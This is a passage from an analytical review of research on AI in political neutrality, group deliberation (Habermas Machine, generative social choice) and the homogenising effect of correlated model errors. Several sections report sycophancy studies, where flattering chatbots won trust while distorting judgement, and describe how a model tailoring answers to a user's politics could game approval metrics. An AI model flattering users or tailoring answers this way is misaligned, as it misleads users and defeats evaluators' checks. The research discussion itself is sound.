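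Trust can help with the other aims. A reader may be more willing to consider an opposing case from a source they trust, and a divided group may find it easier to negotiate from a shared account of the issue. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research in which people resisted opposing views less when a chatbot presented them, because they saw chatbots as less biased and less intent on persuading them. This trust would also make a manipulative chatbot more effective.

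Trust is hard to defend as an end in itself, because a source that misleads both sides and is trusted equally by them is worse than one they both doubt. *Politically Neutral AI* (Stray, 2025), a research proposal, listed truth and non-manipulation as goals alongside trust. It proposed including factual questions and measuring people's political opinions before and after they read the answers. The 2026 study did neither, so it provides evidence about trust but not about whether the models deserved it.

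Even that evidence is limited to first impressions. Participants who approved of a response also tended to say they could trust the AI and would use it again, but they had read only about 150 words from it on each issue. Trust after months of use may depend more on whether its answers turn out to be right.

### Can ratings tell the aims apart?

Participants rated five statements about each response: that they approved of it, and that it was fair, summarised the issue well, included their view and was biased against their view. After reversing the scores for bias, Stray and colleagues found that all five were correlated. They conclude that the statements measure one underlying attitude, as in earlier research on news, where ratings of accuracy, fairness and completeness were also correlated.

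This could happen because good responses tend to have all these qualities, or because people who like a response rate it highly on everything. One result favours the second explanation. People rated an argument for their own side as about as fair as the balanced response, or slightly fairer (by at most 2 per cent), even though it left out the other side's case.

Experiments on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with their users, support the same conclusion. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, people saw flattering chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. The flattering chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme, largely by presenting facts from one side.

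Although the ratings were correlated, moving from a one-sided to a balanced response reduced approval more than it reduced perceived fairness, so the two questions are not interchangeable. But if readers would give similar marks to any response they liked, high marks for fairness or for including their view cannot show that a response achieved fair influence or voice.

People's written comments distinguish the responses better. GPT-5.4-mini sorted the comments from people who liked a response by the reasons they gave. The table shows the percentage of comments that gave each reason:

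| Reason for liking the response | One-sided | Default | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presents both sides even-handedly | 14 | 29 | 66 |
| Expresses the reader's own view well | 32 | 25 | 16 |
| Raises points the reader had not considered | 8 | 7 | 9 |

Readers praised balanced responses far more than one-sided ones for being balanced, but half as much for expressing the reader's own view. They praised them hardly any more for raising new points, so the comments give little sign that balance improved understanding. However, the comments record readers' impressions and don't test what they learned.

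### Flattery and vagueness

If people approve of what pleases them, a model might earn approval through flattery. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* found that flattering models distorted people's judgement of their own conflicts, yet people trusted and preferred those models. In written comments reported in the study's 2025 preprint, people called the flattering and non-flattering models unbiased or objective about equally often (7 and 8 per cent of cases, respectively).

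The definition offers some protection against flattery, because both sides judge the same text and flattering one side should lose approval from the other. Stray and colleagues expect people to object to weak arguments for their own side and misleading arguments for the other. The protection disappears if a chatbot can tailor its answer to the user's politics. A model that gave conservatives the conservative argument and liberals the liberal one would score 0.74 and 0.75, higher than the balanced response that included both arguments. An evaluator therefore has to show both sides the same answer, and check separately whether the model changes its answers to suit the user.

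Vague answers may also win trust. In the Model Slant study, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall told models to take a neutral stance. The models then expressed more ambivalence and users saw them as more neutral, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025). Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that these answers were more likely to contain words such as "careful" and "complex", and that users were more likely to trust them.

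A demand for balance can discourage people from discussing an issue at all. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* describes the Fairness Doctrine, a 1949 American rule that required broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Many people believe it led broadcasters to avoid controversy.

The frontier condition rules out a vague answer only if the researchers have tested another response that both sides like better. The balanced responses in PARETO contained real arguments, but they also opened by acknowledging several perspectives and closed by discussing trade-offs. Testing a version with only the opening and closing would show how much of the approval came from the arguments.

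### More than two sides

Dividing people into two sides for each issue is more flexible than dividing them into liberals and conservatives. Most participants in PARETO gave a mix of liberal and conservative answers across their four issues. But a two-sided division still leaves out the residents of the imaginary town who want 16-year-olds to be able to vote in local elections only.

Stray and colleagues reply that the definition extends to more sides, and suggest choosing them with a method from the theory of fair representation. With n people and k sides, the method guarantees representation to any group of at least n/k people whose opinions are close enough together. In his 2025 post, Stray estimated that it may be practical to consider only three to five groups. With five, a group needs at least 20 per cent of the population to be guaranteed representation. The "local elections only" group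 has 10 per cent, so the town would need ten sides to guarantee it a place.

Equal approval gives every group that counts as a side the same weight, whatever its size. Because minorities often have less power, Stray and colleagues see this as a partial answer to the objection that treating both sides equally favours the powerful. They add that people also dispute which side has more power. However, equal weight makes it matter more which groups count as sides, and Stray warns that someone could manipulate a model by making a fringe position look popular.

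### Questions of fact

Stray and colleagues limited the study to policy questions that depend on values, such as whether to tax carbon emissions, rather than factual ones like whether the climate is changing. They acknowledge that approval is not the same as truth. Andrew Hall, one of the researchers behind Model Slant, similarly told Stanford Graduate School of Business that what users think is neutral may not be factually correct.

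Suppose one side of a dispute holds a false belief. An answer that corrects the belief might score 0.4 with that side and 0.8 with the other, while an answer that treats the fact as uncertain scores 0.6 with both. Both answers are on the frontier, because each scores higher with one side. The rule then selects the misleading answer, because the gap between its two scores is 0.

Stray and colleagues reply that facts and values are hard to separate in most real controversies. They also expect the rule to encourage accuracy, because people will disapprove of misleading arguments from their opponents. They cite evidence that partisan motives can improve fact-checking by ordinary users. If they are right, the better-informed side in the example would rate the misleading answer well below 0.6.

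They leave that prediction to future research, which could test it by adding a false claim to one side's paragraph in randomly chosen copies of a balanced response and comparing their ratings with those of the accurate copies. If the other side's approval did not fall, the rule would not protect against that error.

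## Helping a group agree: the Habermas Machine and generative social choice

People in the PARETO study only rated an answer, but a group that has to act together must also agree on something. An AI model can help by drafting a text that members accept as their common position. One such system, the Habermas Machine, is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Researchers at Google DeepMind prepared about 5,500 questions for it, including "Should we lower the voting age to 16?" *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that tested the system with 5,734 British adults.

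### From private opinions to a group statement

A group usually has five members, who never talk to one another. Each question takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each member privately writes a paragraph giving their position and, usually, their reasons.
2. A language model, trained on statements that earlier participants rated highly, drafts 16 possible group statements.
3. A second model reads each member's opinion and predicts how that member would rank the drafts.
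4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. Four separate runs of steps 2 to 4 produce four winners.
5. The members rank these four themselves, and the same rule picks one.
6. Each member privately criticises the winning statement. The system uses the criticisms to write new statements, the members rank those, and they finally choose between the first winner and the revised one.

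The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares the statements in pairs, and a statement that beats every other one wins. Identical statements do not split the vote. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a follow-up essay on the system, the simulated election in steps 3 and 4 contributed most to how strongly groups endorsed the statements.

### Results with British groups

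To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators were amateurs who received training and could earn a generous bonus for statements that their group preferred. Members preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time, but this is weak evidence about how the machine would compare with professional mediators. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings did not differ detectably on how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

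The criticism step also helped. In three further samples totalling 1,692 people, members chose the revised statement over the first one 64 to 68 per cent of the time. To test whether members preferred the revised statement only because they had put more work into it, Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment in which some of the new statements came from a version of the machine that had not seen the criticisms. Members still ranked the statements that drew on their criticisms higher.

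The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of the question, so a group that splits 80 to 20 scores 60. After using the machine, groups scored about 8 points higher on average. In a group of five, one person crossing from the minority to the majority adds 40 points, so the average rise equals one such switch in every five discussions. In the first of the three samples, the share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

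Another 372 people rated each other's opinions instead of group statements, and their agreement did not change. Reading a range of views was therefore not enough to bring people together; they also needed a text that combined those views. That text may not need to come from an AI, because opinions in the group converged to a similar extent when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's.

The machine produced similar results in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people who matched the British population on age, ethnicity and several other traits. Over three weekly sessions, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent, while opinion on Brexit did not change. Unlike a Deliberative Poll, the assembly did not hear from experts. The machine does not check facts either, so a misinformed group could agree on a statement based on false information.

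### How much minorities count

Tessler and colleagues used software to place each opinion and each group statement on a scale between agreeing and disagreeing with the question. With the majority's opinions set at 0 and the minority's at 1, the first statements averaged 0.29, which matches the minorities' average share of the group, 29 per cent. After the criticisms, the average rose to 0.36, so minorities had somewhat more influence than their share of the group. But a statement could move towards the minority without including the argument the minority cares about most.

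People's own opinions, by contrast, shifted towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that groups moved towards the majority because they had read more majority-leaning statements.

An average weight also does not protect any particular group. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, object that the Schulze method will override a minority to satisfy even a slight majority. Suppose the machine drafts 99 neutral statements and one that insults a tenth of a 100-person group. If members see the neutral statements as interchangeable, the insulting one wins as long as 51 people slightly prefer it.

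Chooi and colleagues propose a standard called the proportional veto core, which gives each coalition a veto in proportion to its size. A coalition T blocks a statement a if all its members prefer every statement in some set S to a, and

μ(S) > 1 − |T|/n

Here n is the number of people in the group, and μ(S) is the probability that a draft from the model belongs to S. The ten insulted people make up a tenth of the group, so they can block the insulting statement if they prefer more than 90 per cent of the drafts to it. They prefer 99 per cent, so the statement is ruled out. In tests on six topics with simulated voters, the Schulze method sometimes chose statements that fell well short of this standard. Nobody has shown how often that happens in real groups.

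A veto lets a minority keep out what it most dislikes, but it does not put the minority's view into the text. It may also favour statements that nobody objects to because they say very little.

### Agreement on vague words

Everyone in the imaginary town could endorse the statement that "young people deserve a voice in the town's future", but the council could not use it to decide whether to let 16-year-olds vote. The follow-up essay warns that a machine built to find statements that very large groups endorse might produce short, bland ones like this. It suggests dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in two further rounds. That would make the process easier to check, since people could read the statement from their own table. But a view with one supporter at each table could be dropped in any of the three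 rounds of compromise.

Vagueness could explain part of the high endorsement in the British groups, but it cannot explain all the results. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by asking people about the original question again, and a bland statement gives nobody a reason to change their answer.

In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) examined the problem on a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users. Each agent interviews its user, writes opinions in the user's name, proposes group statements and ranks those of other agents. The Schulze method then picks a winner. Low and colleagues used ten of the site's deliberations to compare this process with nine other ways of writing a group statement. Two LLM judges decided whether each statement represented an agent's user better than a simple summary did. They also rated how easily someone could act on the statement,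 from 1 for pure principle to 5 for a drafted policy.

| Method | Judge | Beats the simple summary | Ease of acting on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The website's process | GPT-5.4-mini | 62% | 2.2 |
| The website's process | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93% | 1.5 |
| One model told to be specific | GPT-5.4-mini | 26% | 3.9 |
| One model told to be specific | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 2.9 |

Low and colleagues conclude that a group has to trade representation for usefulness, because a statement that names an actor or a deadline will lose some supporters. The size of the loss depends heavily on which model judges the statements. Specificity lowered representation by 36 percentage points when GPT-5.4-mini was the judge, but by only 6 when Claude Haiku 4.5 was. No users rated the statements, so the real loss is unknown.

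The website also shows how viewpoint diversity can disappear before a group starts looking for agreement. Opinions that agents wrote from what they remembered about their users resembled each other more than opinions written after an interview on the topic, although only 33 opinions came from such interviews. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase about technical safety governance. Users could correct what their agents wrote, but only 8 of 91 did. An agreement among such agents may therefore reflect the language model's habits more than the users' views.

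Some critics object to consensus as a goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted people to structure deliberation around consensus. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) favors systems that find agreement among statements people have already written, because a machine that writes the consensus may replace deliberation instead of supporting it. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe several opinions, and that someone may endorse it as a fair record of a "settled disagreement". *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that developers could also prompt the machine to highlight where a group disagrees.

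### One statement for every 20 people

Generative social choice keeps the disagreement visible by producing a short list of statements, each representing a different part of the group. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) combines the mathematics of voting with a language model that can write new statements and predict how people would rate them.

Suppose the town has 100 residents and wants five statements about the voting age. Each statement should represent 100/5 = 20 people, so any 20 residents who share a view should get one. The 60 residents who say yes get three statements, which might give different reasons for lowering the age. Twenty of the 30 who say no get the fourth. That leaves ten opponents and the ten residents who want voting at 16 only in local elections. Neither group is large enough to get its own statement, but both want to keep the age at 18 for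 national elections, and the fifth statement could say so.

The method builds the list one statement at a time. It searches for the statement and group of 20 people for which the group's lowest rating of the statement is as high as possible. It then adds the statement to the list, sets those 20 people aside and repeats the search among the rest.

Fish and colleagues call their guarantee balanced justified representation. Let n be the number of people, k the number of statements, and u_i(α) person i's rating of how well statement α captures their view. The guarantee requires a way of matching each person i to a statement ω(i) on the list, with n/k people per statement (rounded up or down), so that no group S, statement α and rating θ meet all three of these conditions:

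|S| ≥ n/k

u_i(α) ≥ θ for everyone in S

u_i(ω(i)) < θ for everyone in S

The town's list would fail if 20 residents would all give some missing statement at least a 5 but all rate their own statement below 5. It would pass if even one of them rated their own statement at least 5, so the guarantee offers limited protection to a group whose members agree on only some statements. It protects like-minded people better. If all 20 would rate every statement identically, a statement that satisfies one of them satisfies them all, and the list has to contain such a statement.

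Fish and colleagues prove that their method meets this condition against every statement anyone could write, if the model predicts ratings perfectly and always finds the best statement for a group. Real models do neither. On a scale from 0 to 6, GPT-4o's predictions were off by 0.93 on average. A sequel, *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), shows that the guarantee weakens gradually as the model's errors grow. If predictions can be off by one level and everything else is exact, a group may get statements up to two levels worse than the one it could have had. If the model's statements win only 80 per cent as many supporters as the best possible ones, a group needs 25 people instead of 20 to be owed a statement.

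Fish and colleagues tried the method on abortion policy. They used the opinions of 100 Americans to produce five statements: three in favour of abortion rights, one against, and one that expressed discomfort with abortion but supported legal access in cases of special hardship. Another 100 Americans then rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 of these raters to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible. Of the raters, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one chose a rating below "well".

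Much of this success probably comes from having five statements and a favourable matching. When GPT-4o wrote five statements from the same opinions in a single step, 78 people gave their statement one of the top two ratings. Fish and colleagues also looked for groups whose members would all have been better off with a statement from the other list. The largest such group had five people when they tested their own list and nine when they tested GPT-4o's. Both were smaller than the 20 people needed to break the guarantee, although the test covered only a handful of alternative statements.

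The method discourages vagueness because it measures how completely one statement captures a person's view. Fish and colleagues chose this over a design in which people could add up partial agreement across the whole list, which would have favoured inoffensive statements. In the sequel, Boehmer and colleagues also guard against false balance. If nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite, they require nine-tenths of the text to go to the majority's opinion. They tested their system on three sets of drug reviews and one set of suggestions for improving a city in Kentucky. It had the highest average score on all four, but GPT-4o did the scoring. On reviews of an obesity drug, their system scored 3.39 on a scale from 1 to 6, while statements that GPT-4o wrote without reading any reviews scored 3.15. The difference was not statistically significant.

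A list of five statements shows a council which positions a compromise has to satisfy, though it does not settle what the town should do. People can also recognise their own views in the list, which serves the voice aim too.

### Compromises that simulated lawmakers rate

A single compromise can also be written to represent every faction. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) tests this on Swiss political parties, using the coverage measure from OvertonBench. The raters are AI agents that stand in for 138 members of parliament from six parties. Each agent draws on a structured record of one lawmaker's speeches and votes between 2003 and 2023.

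For each of 12 proposals that later went to a popular vote, a model read the positions of a party's agents and wrote four short statements. The agents said how well each statement represented them, software turned their answers into ratings from 1 to 5, and the model revised the best statement using their comments. This went on for five rounds. Gudiño-Rosero sorted each party's lawmakers into factions by their voting records and counted a faction as covered if its agents' average rating was at least 3.75.

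In 47 of 62 cases, the AI's statements covered clearly more factions than the party's own press release on the same proposal.

| Party | Cases with clearly higher coverage | Correlation with ratings based on speeches |
|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 10 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Greens | 9 of 12 | 0.54 |
| FDP.The Liberals | 9 of 10 | 0.43 |
| The Centre | 9 of 10 | 0.25 |
| Swiss People's Party | 7 of 11 | 0.22 |
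| Evangelical People's Party | 3 of 7 | – |

The last column shows how closely the agents' ratings of press releases matched ratings that a model gave after reading the same lawmakers' real speeches on the proposals. The match was poor for The Centre, whose nine wins out of ten would otherwise be among the most impressive results. When Gudiño-Rosero repeated the comparison with ratings based on speeches, The Centre still won six of seven, but the Liberals won only three of seven.

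The experiment can show that a model can fit the recorded concerns of several factions into one short text, and it is an inexpensive way to compare methods of organising the drafting. No lawmaker rated anything, so it cannot show that any of them would sign the result. The comparison with press releases also favours the AI, because its statements were revised over multiple rounds to suit the agents that scored them. The press releases were not revised this way and were written for other purposes, such as persuading voters or projecting unity.

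Gudiño-Rosero raises a further problem with coverage. A statement can present a minority's concern as part of the party's shared position, which pleases the minority but hides the dispute from citizens deciding how to vote. A party that wants to agree on a line may welcome this, but its voters may prefer a list that shows where its members differ.

### Testing whether an agreement holds

In collective decision-making, viewpoint diversity matters most in the input. The output can take a single position. If the town agreed to let 16-year-olds vote in local elections for a trial period, a one-paragraph statement of that agreement would score badly for Overton pluralism but could still settle the matter. An evaluator should therefore first check that people from each side took part and that the model received their reasons in their own words.

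Endorsement needs to be broken down by the side people started on, since a high average can hide a minority that rejects the statement. It also helps to ask members separately whether they agree with the statement and whether they accept it as the outcome of a fair process. Someone who loses the argument may accept the statement without agreeing with it.

The evaluator can detect vagueness by asking members what the statement commits them to, such as whether a 16-year-old could vote in the next national election or whether the rule would apply next year. If people who endorsed the same text give different answers, they have agreed only on its wording. The group can then ask for a more specific version and see how much support it loses.

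It is harder to tell whether a minority was persuaded or worn down. The Habermas Machine removes some of the pressure because members write in private and don't have to face an angry majority. According to the follow-up essay, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. But they went through only one round of criticism, and someone shown a similar statement for the fifth time might endorse it just to finish. Researchers could test this by randomly varying the number of rounds. If minority members give in more often after many rounds but can't name a reason that changed their minds, the process is probably wearing them down. Letting members attach a dissent to the statement would give them an alternative to giving in.

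Tessler and colleagues surveyed people immediately after the discussions, and nothing in the participants' lives depended on the result. A better test would give each group a real decision, such as how to spend a sum of money, and ask a month later whether members would still make the same decision. It would randomise whole groups to the machine, a professional mediator, a list of statements or an exchange of opinions, and analyse the results by group, because members of a group influence one another. As a further safeguard for high-stakes decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest that participants vote on the AI's list alongside statements they wrote themselves, and adopt the list only if no large enough group would have been better off with one of the participants' statements.

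## Errors and ideas across many answers: the Artificial Hivemind study

The Habermas Machine experiments tested whether people accepted a group's statement, not whether it was correct. Accuracy also matters when a group makes a decision. If the imaginary town lowers its voting age, the council will have to estimate turnout among 16- and 17-year-olds, and that estimate can be compared with the actual turnout after the election. If every councillor asks an AI model and gets the same wrong number, discussing it will not help.

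### How a group can be more accurate than its members

Suppose the true turnout is 50 per cent and three councillors guess 40, 60 and 65. Their average is 55, which is closer to the truth than any of the three guesses because some of the errors cancel. For n guesses g_i with average ḡ, and a true value t,

(ḡ − t)² = (1/n) Σ (g_i − t)² − (1/n) Σ (g_i − ḡ)²

The squared error of the average equals the average squared error minus the variance of the guesses. For the councillors' original guesses, that is 141.7 − 116.7 = 25. If all three councillors instead copy the answer 60 from the same AI model, it is 100 − 0 = 100. The copied guesses have a lower average squared error than the originals (100 compared with 141.7), but the group's average is now off by 10 points instead of 5.

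Variety helps a group when people's guesses miss in different directions, but the equation does not show that more varied guesses make a group more accurate. Douven (2026) points out in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* that the equation is only algebra and that its terms cannot change independently. If the third councillor guesses 95 instead of 65, the variance rises from 116.7 to 516.7, but the average squared error rises even more, so the group's squared error goes from 25 to 225.

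Over many questions, an evaluator can measure this as the correlation between errors. It is 1 when two sources' errors rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 when one source's errors reveal nothing about the other's. If k equally accurate sources have an average error correlation of ρ, then averaging them removes about as much random error as averaging this many independent sources:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

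With a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, nine sources are worth 1.8 independent ones. Adding more sources can never raise that number above 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

### Do diverse problem-solvers beat the best ones?

In 2004, Lu Hong and Scott Page published a theorem, often summarised as "diversity trumps ability", that under certain assumptions a random group of problem-solvers beats a group of the best individual ones. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives an example with four possible solutions, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, worth 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Suppose one solver, Ada, can only improve *a* to *b* and *c* to *d*, while another, Ben, can only improve *b* to *c*. If all four starting points are equally likely, Ada reaches an average value of 0.75 and Ben 0.69. Two copies of Ada still average 0.75, because both get stuck at *b*. But Ada and Ben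 together always reach *d*, because Ben can improve *b* to *c* and Ada can then improve *c* to *d*.

The theorem needs several assumptions:

- Everyone values the solutions in the same way, and exactly one solution is best.
- Nobody ever makes a solution worse.
- Every solver sometimes fails to find the best solution, but for every other solution, someone in the pool can improve it.
- Solvers take turns until nobody can make further progress.
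- One solver is best on average, and the pool contains unlimited copies of each solver.

The main criticism, from the mathematician Abigail Thompson and then Romaniega, is that these assumptions practically contain the conclusion. A large random group will include someone who can help at every sticking point, while the "best" group consists of copies of one person who all get stuck in the same place. Romaniega argues that a group benefits from having someone who can make improvements the others cannot, which is a kind of ability. Romaniega also proves that under different assumptions, which rule out copies, the group chosen for ability does better.

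The philosopher Daniel Singer replied to Thompson in 2019 that the mixed groups in Hong and Page's computer simulations did well because they were diverse, not because their members were chosen at random. One can also defend the theorem as a proof of what is possible, which does not need realistic assumptions, but such a proof does not show how often diverse groups win. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) cites Hong and Page for the claim that diversity plays a critical role in how well human groups solve problems, which is more than the theorem can establish.

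The assumption of identical copies is unrealistic for a human team, but it fairly describes a thousand people who all take their answer from the same chatbot. The assumption that everyone values the solutions the same way is a bigger problem for contested questions. Residents who disagree about votes at 16 may want different things, and in that case no single solution is best for all of them.

### What Artificial Hivemind measured

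In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied how much AI answers vary when a question has many good answers. They collected 26,070 such queries from real conversations with chatbots. More than half were requests for creative content, and 15 per cent were for help with brainstorming. The researchers put 100 of the queries to over 70 models, 50 times each, and reported detailed results for 25 of the models. Software scored how similar the responses were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum.

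Models often gave very similar responses when given the same query repeatedly. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity between a model's responses was above 0.8, even though the settings allowed plenty of randomness. With a sampling method designed to produce more variety, 61 per cent of response pairs still scored above 0.8.

Different models also gave similar responses, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most of the 1,250 responses compared time to a river, and a smaller cluster compared it to a weaver. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

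These scores do not show that the models vary less than people do. Randomly paired responses scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but most pairs answered different queries, and Jiang and colleagues warn that this is not a fair baseline. Two people describing the same phone case would also write similar things. Other studies have compared models with people. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) pooled five datasets of ideas from people and from GPT-3 or GPT-4, and found that the AI ideas were more alike than the human ideas, by 0.09 on a similar scale. Yang, Wenger and So also found that newer open models were less varied than people on creative tasks.

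Attempts to make models' answers more varied have had modest success. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, had models reason in one of 14 other languages before answering in English. For Qwen3-8B, this raised the average number of distinct answers in 15 attempts from 4.3 to 5.4. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that some prompts made individual ideas more original, but ideas from different models still resembled each other.

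Jiang and colleagues also tested the automatic raters that developers use to score responses, including LLM judges. They had 25 people rate each of 750 responses and compare each of 500 pairs. The automatic scores matched the average human rating less well when people considered the responses about equally good or when they disagreed about them. Some of the drop among equally good responses is unavoidable, because there is little difference in quality to detect.

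The weakness could still make models more repetitive, because post-training amplifies small differences in reward. If an automatic rater scores the river metaphor slightly higher than an equally good one, the model may end up using it nearly every time. Jiang and colleagues did not test whether this happened.

*Artificial Hivemind* warns about the homogenisation of human thought, but it measures the similarity of text. Its measurements are only indirectly relevant to collective decision-making, because texts can be similar without containing similar errors. "Turnout will be 30 per cent" and "turnout will be 70 per cent" are almost the same sentence, but they would lead the council to print very different numbers of ballots. Two essays with very different wording can also contain the same false statistic.

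### Different models, the same mistakes

Studies that score models against known answers provide more direct evidence. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority answer from 100 people counted as correct. On 1,000 sentence pairs, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to only 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes. The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

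*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern in multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. The table compares majority votes with the best single model in both studies.

| Task | Models voting | Majority vote correct | Best single model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging sentence pairs, first dataset | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
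| Judging sentence pairs, second dataset | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the better explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

Voting can still help, because someone choosing a single model in advance might not pick the best one, which the researchers identified only after scoring them all. In the first row, the vote beat the models' average of 67.5 per cent by 4.5 points. But Kohli estimates that nine models with independent errors would have reached about 94 per cent. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the Colombian questions, but a majority vote rejects a correct answer that only one model gives.

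Better models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, but a second model may be less likely to catch the ones that remain.

Forecasts of real events are closer to what the town council needs. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for people.

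Part of the correlation between the models' errors comes from events nobody could have foreseen. If two forecasters sensibly give an event a 10 per cent chance and it happens, both are off by 90 points. The human range comes from earlier research, so a fair comparison would need people's errors on the same 568 questions.

Douven tested whether the differences that remain between models can improve a group's forecasts. Fifteen models forecast 94 events that were decided after their training data ended. Their forecasts were graded with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. The plain average of the models scored 0.313. A formula with weights fitted to earlier questions scored 0.241. It gave more weight to models whose errors were unusual than to models that were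 accurate.

This suggests that a weak model can improve a group if it makes different mistakes from the others. But most of the improvement could have come from making overconfident forecasts more cautious, since always answering 50 per cent would also have beaten the plain average by a wide margin. The formula still captured some useful information, because it was better than the plain average at giving higher probabilities to events that happened than to those that did not.

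### People who use the same AI

When people use the same AI model, their work can become more alike even as each person's work gets better. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which raters judged AI-assisted stories more creative, but the stories were more similar to one another.

Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, gave people more freedom in how they used the AI. In one experiment, 200 people wrote short stories, and in another, 400 wrote pitches for a digital camera. Half of each group could use GPT-5 mini. The AI's first drafts were very similar to each other. People edited away much of the similarity, but the AI-assisted texts were still significantly more alike than the unaided ones in 19 of 28 comparisons of meaning and style. In the stories, people's edits made the wording about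 as varied as in unaided stories, while content and style remained more alike, so a measure of word variety alone would have missed the remaining similarity.

Some participants could win a bonus for originality, and the others for quality. The originality bonus made AI-assisted pitches more varied on six of seven measures, but they were still less varied than pitches by people without AI. In the smaller story experiment, the originality bonus had no clear effect.

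The design of the assistant may also matter. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026), people wrote essays alone, with one AI assistant, or with two assistants that had different roles. The average similarity between the ideas in different people's essays was 0.735 without AI, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. The difference between one assistant and none was small but statistically significant, while the difference between one and two was not significant (p = 0.065). The two assistants were also different models, so even a clear benefit might have come from the models or the roles. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), users' ideas became more varied when the model asked them questions instead of making suggestions.

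None of this shows that groups make worse decisions, because a group can lose variety without losing the idea it needs. There is less evidence on judgement. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people could consult an AI that was usually wrong. They almost stopped saying "I don't know", and when they weren't rewarded for accuracy, they became more confident and far less accurate. The experiments tested individuals, but if everyone in a group accepts the same wrong advice, averaging their answers will not remove the error.

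Spiro looked for such an effect among Metaculus forecasters, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The forecasters did not move detectably closer to the models' forecasts than their movement towards the truth would explain. But the study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, so it cannot rule one out. These forecasters were also much more accurate than the models and had little reason to copy them.

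Groups can protect themselves by collecting people's judgements before anyone sees the AI's. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure in which a person and an AI judge a case separately and, if they disagree, a second person decides. They simulated it with recorded judgements from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. In all ten datasets, the procedure was more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

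People who saw correct AI advice that contradicted their own judgement adopted it only 34 per cent of the time. A second person who had not seen the advice agreed with the correct AI in 71 per cent of disagreements. When the AI was wrong, however, the second person rejected its answer only 47 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for people who had seen the advice. The procedure did better overall because the AI was right in 77 per cent of cases, so it might do worse with a less accurate AI. It also needed a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, and some of the benefit may come from that extra person.

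### Many short answers or one long one

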